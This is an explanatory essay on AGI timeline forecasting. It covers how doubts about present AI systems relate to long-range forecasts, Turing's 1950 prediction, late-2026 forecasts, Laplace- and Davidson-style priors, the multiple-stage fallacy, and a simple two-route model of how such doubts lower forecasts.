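# How confident long-range AI forecasts can be when present systems are in doubt

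## What is being forecast and what is being doubted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Since the first electronic computers, researchers have tried to predict when such a system will appear, and their answers run from next year to never. Some name a single year, some give a range, and others attach a probability to a date, sometimes as late as 2100.

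A separate body of writing deals with what present AI systems cannot do. A person can consistently hold that today's systems are far from human ability and that machines will reach it within the century. But readers easily confuse doubts about present systems with doubts about the forecast. They may take an engineer's complaint that a chatbot has forgotten yesterday's instructions as a denial that AGI is coming, or a forecaster's high odds of AGI by 2100 as an endorsement of today's chatbots.

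### Five claims and how they connect

Take X to be some ability that AGI would need, for instance learning an unfamiliar job over a few weeks. People run together five claims:

- This system cannot do X.
- This method will never yield X.
- AGI will not arrive by a given year.
- AGI will arrive some time this century.
- AGI is possible at all.

The claim "this system cannot do X" is about one product at one date, and a good test can more or less settle it. The claim "this method will never yield X" covers every system that anyone will ever build with that method, at any size and cost, so no single test can establish it. If the second claim is true, today's systems also lack X, provided their makers used only that method. But if today's systems lack X, it does not follow that the method will never yield it, because next year's larger system may succeed where this year's failed.

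Neither claim implies a date. To conclude from a missing ability that AGI will not arrive by 2035, one must also assume something about how long people will need to supply it. Someone who thinks the present method is hopeless must also assume that no other method, and no extension of this one, will be ready by 2035. That may well be true, but it is a forecast about research, which cannot be checked by testing a chatbot.

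A person who denies that AGI will arrive by 2035 must also deny that it will arrive by any earlier year, but can still expect it in 2036. Denying that AGI will arrive by a given year contradicts "AGI will arrive this century" only if that year is the century's last. The same holds for probabilities. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 can give it any chance from 5% upwards of arriving by 2100, but someone who gives it a 30% chance of arriving this century cannot give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2035.

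Anyone who expects AGI this century must also think it possible, but people can think it possible without committing to a date. Denying that AGI is possible is the boldest position, because it implies that no method will ever produce AGI and that every proposed date is wrong.

Logically independent claims can still be evidence for or against each other. Someone who expected the present method to produce AGI by 2030, and then loses faith in it, should sharply lower their probability of AGI by 2030 and make a smaller cut to their probability of AGI by 2100. The size of the smaller cut depends on how much of the probability for 2100 rested on that method.

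### Turing's forecast of 1950

The mathematician Alan Turing made an early and famous forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when his machines could do almost nothing of the kind he was forecasting. He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions two hidden players, a human and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to programme computers with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game well. He meant well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance "of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning".

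The 70 per cent in Turing's forecast is part of the target, not a measure of how sure he was. The machine had to fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten, whereas an interrogator who guessed would be wrong in about five. Turing gave no number for his confidence that such a machine would exist by about 2000; he wrote "I believe". He also forecast that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

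The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of what Turing thought the imitation game might need. Of his own experiments, he mentions a small programme that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and a "child-machine" that he had taught a few things, though by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a real success. He worried less about storage than about programming. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. The arithmetic is about right, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is roughly 1.1 × 10⁹. But the calculation assumes the fifty years and derives the number of workers, so it shows that the date was not absurd without giving a reason to expect it. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", Turing wrote, and he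 suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his forecast, and he described two of his own analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". He wrote that the only really satisfactory evidence would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment.

Much of the paper answers objections, and the answers bear mainly on whether a thinking machine is possible; they don't establish when one will exist. One objection is that, by Gödel's theorem and related results, any such machine must fail on some questions. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits. He also argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so new tasks don't require new kinds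 of machine.

Other objections take the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought people reached these conclusions by unconscious induction from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them clumsy and narrow. Much of the trouble was that most of those machines had very little storage. Turing's criticism of induction applies to any inference from "this system cannot" to "no machine ever will". It does not show that a capable machine will be built, and induction from a short record of rapid improvement is no safer.

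Turing also distinguished between what a machine cannot do and what it has not been shown to do. Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed with Douglas Hartree that she was judging from the evidence she had, which gave her no reason to think the machine could originate anything. That evidence did not settle whether it could have done so with a suitable programme and enough storage and speed. Many reports that a system "cannot" do something likewise mean only that the testers have not yet seen it do so.

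### The terms of a forecast

Two forecasters who name different years may be forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its research as well as the staff do would be a candidate. High-level machine intelligence, the term in the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, is a stricter standard that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A program that argued cases better than any barrister but cost more would not qualify. Full automation of labour, in the same surveys, is reached when machines could fully take over every occupation,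 whether or not employers have put them to work. Definitions that look much alike can produce dates decades apart. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation.

A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2040 gives even odds that it will have arrived by then. The median need not be the most likely single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario of superhuman AI, *AI 2027*, after the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks that progress might take much longer. For example, a person could give 15% to 2027, more than to any other year, and still not reach a cumulative 50% until 2031.

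Cumulative probability is the chance that the event will have happened by a given date, for example 10% by 2030, 45% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. As the date moves later, the probability may level off but cannot fall.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. AGI can arrive only once, if at all, so a forecaster has to build a track record on other questions. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

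Writers also call forecasts "optimistic" or "pessimistic", but both words can describe the same date. An early date for AGI is optimistic to someone who hopes it will cure diseases and pessimistic to someone who expects it to escape human control. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the "doom timeline" from *AI 2027* had been pushed back, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. The new date is pessimistic about the speed of the technology but welcome to anyone who fears the doom. "Short timeline" (AGI within about ten years) and "long timeline" (AGI only after several decades) are clearer because they refer only to the date.

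### Forecasts in late 2026

Present systems do best on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the length of software task that a system completes half the time. For easily checked tasks, that length is around twenty times longer than on the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that systems' performance on real research work lags far behind their performance on benchmarks.

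Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward; Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the new figures. Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their expectations on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and its host summarised them in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The figure below for Metaculus, a website where many people forecast the same questions, is older and comes from a review that RAND completed in early 2026.

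| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What has to arrive | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI, in the loose sense of human-level AI | Tom's Guide |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Superhuman AI Researcher": an AI that can take over AI research | thezvi |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": an AI that can automate all white-collar work | thezvi |
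| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% before 2029 | AIs more competent than any human expert, by way of an intelligence explosion | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 | AIs more competent than any human expert, by way of an intelligence explosion | Patel |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median 2040 | Full automation | Patel |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | About five years from 2025 | The site's criteria for "weak" and "strong" AGI, some of which include robotics | Sarma and colleagues |

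Only Kokotajlo and Erdil are answering the same question, which is whether AIs will overtake every expert by 2029 and do so through an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems, and so on at growing speed. Neither man's figure covers AIs overtaking every expert through ordinary steady progress. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence that better AIs could keep accelerating progress for long with a fixed stock of computing hardware. He therefore gives the combined outcome roughly a 20% chance before 2029, and gives full automation by 2040 a 50% chance.

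Hassabis's forecast is the hardest to score because he gives no probability or firm definition. It has also changed quickly. Tom's Guide reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025 and about 2030 in May 2026. It also reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the matter seriously, which is a reason to be a little careful about treating his dates as what he believes.

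The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. One of its forecasters had a median date for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 the following April and 2035 by November 2025, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. That August the project reported slightly shorter timelines again, and in November Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters, moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

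The biggest reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out, the report relies on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and on unpublished data. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November change but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

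Some of the people who forecast the earliest dates also doubt present systems. In April 2026 Hassabis said researchers still had to work out how to make systems learn continuously from experience, remember better, and reason without elementary mistakes. Six months later he predicted that AGI would arrive in two to three years. Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities.

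## How a probability for the whole century is built

Someone can think AGI is unlikely in any particular year, have no idea which year it will arrive, and still be fairly confident that it will arrive before 2100, because many small chances add up. Anyone who gives a very low probability for the whole century therefore has to assume that the yearly chances are small enough to stay very low even when added together.

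### A constant yearly rate

Suppose that AGI has the same probability h of arriving in every year, provided it has not arrived already. This h is the yearly rate. The probability of getting through t years without AGI is (1 − h)^t, which for small h is almost exactly exp(−ht). The probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t is therefore

1 − exp(−ht).

If the chance of AGI arriving is 1% a year, the chance that it arrives is about 10% within ten years and 63% within a hundred. The hundred-year figure is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if AGI hasn't already arrived. Over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, the chance is 52%, but the chance that AGI arrives in the 2060s is only about 7%. A forecaster who uses this rate should accept an even-odds bet that AGI arrives by the end of 2100, but not that it arrives in any particular decade.

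The formula also works backwards, from a forecast for 2100 to the rate it implies.

| Chance of AGI by 2100 | Constant yearly rate | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 0.39% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.94% | 9% |
| 75% | 1.9% | 17% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 27% |

A forecaster who puts the chance by 2100 under 5% must assume an annual rate below about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, for 74 years. That is a strong claim about the 2070s and 2080s, when the researchers, the machines and probably the methods will be different.

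A high forecast for the century also requires high probabilities over shorter periods. At a constant rate, 90% by 2100 implies better than a one-in-four chance within ten years. If the rate varies, only its total over the period matters, so someone who expects nothing for twenty years can still reach 90%, but the rate must then average about 4.3% a year for the rest of the century.

### When the rate is unknown

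Nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI arriving, and using a single best guess gives the wrong answer over long periods. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 3% a year, with even odds. The average is 1.55%, which over 74 years would give a 68% chance of AGI by 2100. But the chance by 2100 is 7% if the low rate is right and 89% if the high rate is right, and the average of those is 48%. Over ten years, the two methods differ by only about one percentage point.

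The years that have passed without AGI are also evidence about the rate. At 3% a year, the chance of seventy years without AGI is about 12%, while at 0.1% it is 93%. So a person who thought the two rates equally likely in 1956 should now give the 3% rate a probability of about 12%, which lowers their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 from 48% to 17%.

Two possible rates are too few, and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed for all of them. He asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of the unknown daily chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. For AGI the same reasoning goes like this. If each year's chance of success is q, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. The average of that over all values of q is 1/(n + 1). The average probability of n + k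 failures is likewise 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing 1/(n + k + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that another k years fail when n have failed already. What remains is the chance of success within those k years:

k/(n + k + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes n = 70. With k = 74, Laplace's rule gives 74/145, or 51%, by 2100.

But the rule also gives a 50% chance that the field would succeed in its first year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, rising to 99% if each lasts a month and falling to 83% if each lasts two years. All of these numbers would have seemed implausible in 1956, since ambitious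 research projects rarely succeed right away.

Davidson's remedy is to keep Laplace's method of learning from failure and change the starting point. Laplace's rule works as if researchers had already seen one success and one failure before they began. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If p is the probability of success in the first year, he needs 1/p − 1 of them. After n real years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(1/p + n), and the chance for the next k years is

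k/(1/p − 1 + n + k).

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. The value of p also determines how many years of trying it takes to reach even odds of success in the model. If p is 1/300, it takes 299 years.

| First-year probability p | Seen from 1956: within 100 years | Seen from the end of 2026: within ten years | Seen from the end of 2026: by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 12% | 51% |
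| 1/50 | 67% | 8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The seventy years of failure greatly lower the forecast of someone who had expected quick success. Without them, Laplace's rule would give 99% for a 74-year period instead of 51%. But at p = 1/300 they only reduce the figure from 20% to 17%, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from seventy years without success. The lack of success since 1956 is therefore a weaker argument than it sounds. To get below 5% by 2100 in this model, p has to be under about 1/1,340. Nearly all the scepticism must then come from having thought, before anyone tried, that the job would probably take more than thirteen centuries. Davidson similarly concluded that a probability much below 5% for 2036, the year he mainly studied, has to rest on the starting assumption.

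### Choosing the starting point

So p matters a great deal, but there is little evidence for its value. Davidson looked for evidence in reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he lowered his estimate of p, taking 1/300 as a cautious value and 1/50 as a hopeful one.

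Davidson found other comparisons less useful. If history has seen about two developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, then p should be under 1/130. His best data came from mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of settling a notable open conjecture in the next year. But he trusted this comparison least, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

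He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the arguments for it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three would move the figure for 2100 from 17% up to 30% or down to 7%.

One objection is that the same reasoning makes every ambitious technology look likely. A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the work, mentioned mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that outpaces ageing. Davidson had already considered this problem. He supposed that scientific fields were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, judged that they would produce less than one success every twenty years, and concluded that p should be below 1/100. This limit removes the more absurd results, but it rests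 partly on his judgement about which results are absurd.

A more basic objection is that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to give it a probability. A reader raised this in a comment on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's visual guide to the model. Nobody in 1957 was in fact making an attempt that might have produced AGI. Davidson replies that readers need not take the trials literally. He tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so the chance of success starts near zero and rises. After about fifty years, this version and the original agree to within a factor of two, but only because he fits them to the same probability for the first hundred years and makes no assumption about how many steps remain. Someone who is sure that several hard steps remain has a good reason to give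 a lower probability.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Calendar years are an odd measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried a version in which each 1% increase in total researcher-years counts as one trial. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then counts as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This allows for later discoveries being harder to make.

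He estimated that American research in general grows 4.3% a year, which takes the total through about four such steps a year. Based on the number of published papers, he put the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, or more than ten steps. Using the higher rate raised his central estimate for 2036 from about 4% to about 8%.

Davidson's estimate rose to about 15% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop a single system. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and spending on the largest systems was also rising fast. Davidson considered one future in which the most expensive system of 2036 uses $100 million of computing and another in which it uses $100 billion. Part of the rise to 15%, however, came from giving half the weight to versions that start counting trials only recently and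 so include few past failures.

He combined the three ways of counting, at first giving each 30% of the weight and giving the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI will never come, however much effort goes in. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI would probably have arrived before 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

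The figures for 2100 depend on forecasts of researcher numbers and computing that Davidson himself calls crude. Neither is likely to keep growing at recent rates for eighty years. If the number of researchers levels off, each 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last, so the yearly chance falls.

### What the model leaves out

Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He asked what that person should believe about the chance of AGI, leaving out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what researchers expect. The result is a prior, a probability to start from before looking at that more specific evidence.

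By 2026 the calculation omits most of the evidence people argue about. At p = 1/300, the chance of AGI in the coming year fell from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026. Language models learned to complete long software tasks in that time, but the calculation counts those years only as six more failures to produce AGI. It includes neither the measurements behind the short timelines of late 2026 nor the reports that the same models cannot learn on the job.

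Leaving out evidence about existing systems can also make the estimate too high. In 2021 Davidson suggested that these systems might be too far from AGI for it to arrive within five years. When he allowed for this by assuming no AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and as cheaply. No such program had appeared by the end of 2025, so 4.6% is now the relevant figure from his central inputs.

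The yearly version of this prior gives AGI only a 51% chance by 2100, even with Laplace's implausible starting point. A forecaster who gives it 80% must get the rest from evidence about how AI works and how quickly it is improving.

### Very low probabilities

Some people put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. In Davidson's model, someone with that estimate would have had to believe in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than seventy million years.

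It is also a remarkable claim about one's own judgement. A well-calibrated person who says "one in a million" is wrong about once in every million such claims. If they wrote one prediction a minute, eight hours a day, about what technology will not do in the next hundred years, they would need nearly six years to finish the million, and only about one could be wrong. People are nowhere near this well calibrated. In psychologists' experiments, people who say they are 99% sure of an answer are wrong much more often than once in a hundred times.

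A tiny probability is reasonable when a good model supports it. If a lottery sold ten million tickets, a given ticket has one chance in ten million. No such count exists for future inventions, and even if a forecaster had a model of AI research that gave a one-in-a-million chance of AGI this century, the model might be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that it is, and a 10% chance of AGI in that case, the probability of AGI is at least one in a thousand. Routes to AGI that the model overlooks also raise the probability. If there is a 5% chance that scientists this century learn to copy a brain in working detail, and a 10% chance that the copy thinks as well as the original, that route alone gives 0.5%, five thousand times the model's estimate.

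Experts who call a technology impossible have often considered only one way of building it. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) cite a 1920 New York Times editorial that called spaceflight impossible because nothing can push against a vacuum. The writer overlooked that a rocket pushes against the propellant it throws out. They argue that to show a technology will not arrive, one has to rule out every way of building it, including ways nobody has thought of yet. They add that other experts have been just as wrong in promising moon bases, flying cars and anti-ageing therapies.

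*Overconfident Pessimism* makes a similar point about scientists who say that technology is very hard to predict and then insist that some invention is at least a certain number of decades away. If they know that little, their range of possible dates should widen in both directions.

This argument is convincing against a probability of one in a million but very weak against 3%. A person who says 3% expects to be wrong about three such claims in a hundred, which is an ordinary level of confidence. Ignorance does not make the answer 50% either, because two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. The argument is equally strong against anyone who is 99.9999% sure that AGI will arrive.

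### Multiplying the required steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a very low probability of AGI by 2043. They divided the outcome into ten requirements and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had been met. They were writing for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by that date at anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability |
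|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail the work | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail the work | 90% |
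| A severe depression does not derail the work | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the five technical requirements alone multiply to about 1.1%. The target is demanding because it requires AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and is already in use on a large scale. An AGI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments but cost too much to run would not count.

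The lowest number in the list, 16%, depends heavily on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that an AGI will probably need something within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also expect computer hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within fifteen years. Davidson used a median estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith, who thought about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what the brain does, which is 100,000 to a million times fewer. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's figure should raise the 16% a good deal.

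Critics call this way of forecasting the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that it gives "systematically low answers", though its author is only 75% confident of being largely right. The problem is the probabilities people supply, not the multiplication, since the probability of A and B is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

One difficulty in multiplying conditional probabilities is taking full account of the conditions. Suppose AGI requires five steps, and it is equally likely that the whole problem is easy, so that each step has a 90% chance of success, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%. The right answer is 30%, because success at the first step is strong evidence that the problem is easy. Given that success, the second step has an 82%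 chance, and each later step has about a 90% chance if the earlier ones succeed.

People are also reluctant to call anything more than 80% likely. Multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives 11%, whatever the subject, while ten at 95% give 60%. And a list of requirements may describe only one of several routes to the outcome.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer that their steps are general enough to cover many routes and that each probability takes the success of earlier steps into account. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power stations far faster than today's, but also runs a greater risk of war and heavy regulation, so earlier successes can lower a later probability as well as raise it. This defence is partly fair, but the 60% for robots still looks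 low, because by that step the world already has cheap AGIs that learn faster than people and could help design the robots.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A person who lists ten routes to AGI, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent will get a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If one unsolved problem blocks all ten, the true figure is barely above 10%.

A low probability of AGI by 2043 is weak evidence about 2100, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think their kind of AGI "rather likely by 2100". More time raises the probability of every step. Ten steps at 58% each multiply to 0.4%, roughly their result for 2043, while ten at 95% each multiply to 60%. In a similar example from Davidson, AGI requires solving three independent problems, all unsolved since 1956, and Laplace's rule applies to each. As of 2020, the chance of solving all three is 0.8% by 2036 and 22%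 by 2120.

### Why a high estimate stays below certainty

Most of the disruptions that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry about would delay AGI without preventing it. They suppose that a severe depression comes about once in two hundred years and has an even chance of pushing AGI past 2043. A ten-year delay matters much less to a forecast for 2100 than to one for 2043. An invasion of Taiwan might stop most production of AI chips, but other countries would then have decades to build factories. The serious threats to AGI arriving this century are a catastrophe from which research never recovers and a halt, deliberate or not, that lasts for generations.

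Suppose the yearly rate for AGI is 3%, which by itself gives 89% by 2100, and add a yearly chance c of some event that ends AI research for good. The probability of AGI within t years becomes

h/(h + c) × (1 − exp(−(h + c)t)).

With c at 0.2%, the chance by 2100 drops from 89% to 85%.

There may also be an obstacle nobody has foreseen. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. The leaders of a project to simulate it expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the simulated worm still could not crawl or eat in 2023. A forecaster can't estimate the effect of an unknown obstacle directly but can set aside some probability for it, as Davidson did with his 10% for AGI never arriving. Setting aside 10% here lowers the 85% to 76%. Even with unlimited time, the total could not pass 84%. These inputs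 are illustrative, but they show how a forecaster can think AGI quite likely in any given decade and still end up well short of 90% for the century.

The probability also depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI only had to exist, at any price and without robots or mass production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own numbers would give roughly 9% by 2043 instead of 0.4%. People may also raise the standard as machines improve, so that a system a forecaster would have called AGI in 2026 no longer counts in 2090. A forecaster who uses a loose definition has to allow for this, and can be more confident about what machines will be able to do than about whether anyone will call it AGI.

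## How doubts about present systems change the forecast

Doubts about present systems should lower a forecast by an amount that depends on how distant the forecast date is and what the doubter thinks is hard. A simple model quantifies both effects.

### Two routes to AGI

Suppose that AGI can come about in one of two ways. Present methods may be enough, so that larger and better-trained versions of today's systems will get there. In that case AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. Or researchers may first have to find a new method, and then the chance is only 1.5% a year. If w is the probability that present methods are enough, the chance of AGI within t years is

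w × (1 − exp(−0.15t)) + (1 − w) × (1 − exp(−0.015t)).

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured either rate, and a reader who prefers other values can put them into the formula.

| Illustrative assumptions | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% that present methods are enough | 30% | 64% | 84% |
| A doubt cuts the 50% to 20% | 16% | 45% | 74% |
| The same doubt also cuts the new-method rate to 0.5% a year | 13% | 29% | 45% |

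A forecaster's probability that present methods are enough for AGI could drop from 50% to 20% if researchers tested today's best systems and found that none could learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks. The forecaster would have to judge this result four times as probable if AGI needs a new method as it would be if present methods were enough. This likelihood ratio of four changes even odds to four to one against present methods, which is a probability of 20%.

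The five-year forecast then loses almost half its value, and the 75-year forecast loses about 12%. Nearly nine-tenths of the original five-year figure came from the possibility that present methods are enough, because five years is very little time to find and develop a new one. Over 75 years, the search for a new method has a 68% chance of success, so the forecast depends much less on whether present methods work. In percentage points, doubt about language models lowers the forecast most in the early 2040s, about 17 years ahead, when it drops from 57% to 36%.

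The last row of the table covers a forecaster who instead concludes from the same test that learning a job is hard for machines whatever the method, and so cuts the new-method rate as well. The 75-year figure then falls to 45%. Two people can accept the same test result and still differ by almost thirty percentage points in their forecasts for the century, because one takes it as evidence about language models and the other as evidence about the whole problem. A useful question for anyone who doubts present systems is why the missing ability should be easier to achieve with the next method.

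Ten years without AGI would have much the same effect as the doubt. It would lower the 50% to about 21% and the chance of AGI in the following year from 8% to 4%, even though neither of the two rates had changed.

The model leaves out any effect of one route on the other. Disappointment with language models might send money and researchers towards new methods, or it might drive investors out of the field. Present systems might also help people find the new method, and this possibility is now the most important one in the argument about near dates.

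### Five people who doubt present systems

The positions people actually hold fit the model to different degrees. The table covers Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host; Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a start-up; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry; Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist.

| Who and when | What present systems lack | Expected within about ten years | Expected within the century |
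|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | A much lower yearly chance after about 2030 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Learning on the job | Large revenues by 2030, but not the automation of all knowledge work | AGI in "the next decade or two" |
| Patel, November 2026 | Learning on the job | By 2030, AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Follows from the earlier date |
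| LeCun, 2026 | A grasp of the physical world | No human-level AI from language models | Progress through another method, with no date attached |
| Marcus, autumn 2025 | Reliability | More value from specialised tools than from general ones | No date attached |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Efficient learning, and several other advances | AGI after about a decade of work | Success, since he thinks the problem tractable |
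| Brooks, 2019 | Unaided driving on any road, among much else | No AGI | Probably no AGI; his date is 2300 |

### Patel's changing dates

Patel (2025) spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast and, in June 2025, rated language models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their failure to improve troubled him more than the low score. He could teach a model his taste during a session, but it was lost by the next one. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

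Even so, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, but he thought seven years was a long time, because OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years earlier. He seriously doubted the present method, but he expected researchers to find what it lacked at a fairly high rate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this and had a similar date in mind, but he disputed that people and AI systems learn in fundamentally different ways. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works in roughly the same way. Greenblatt says AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and need far more examples, but are improving at both. If he is right, AI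 systems' failure to learn on the job is only weak evidence that AGI needs a new method.

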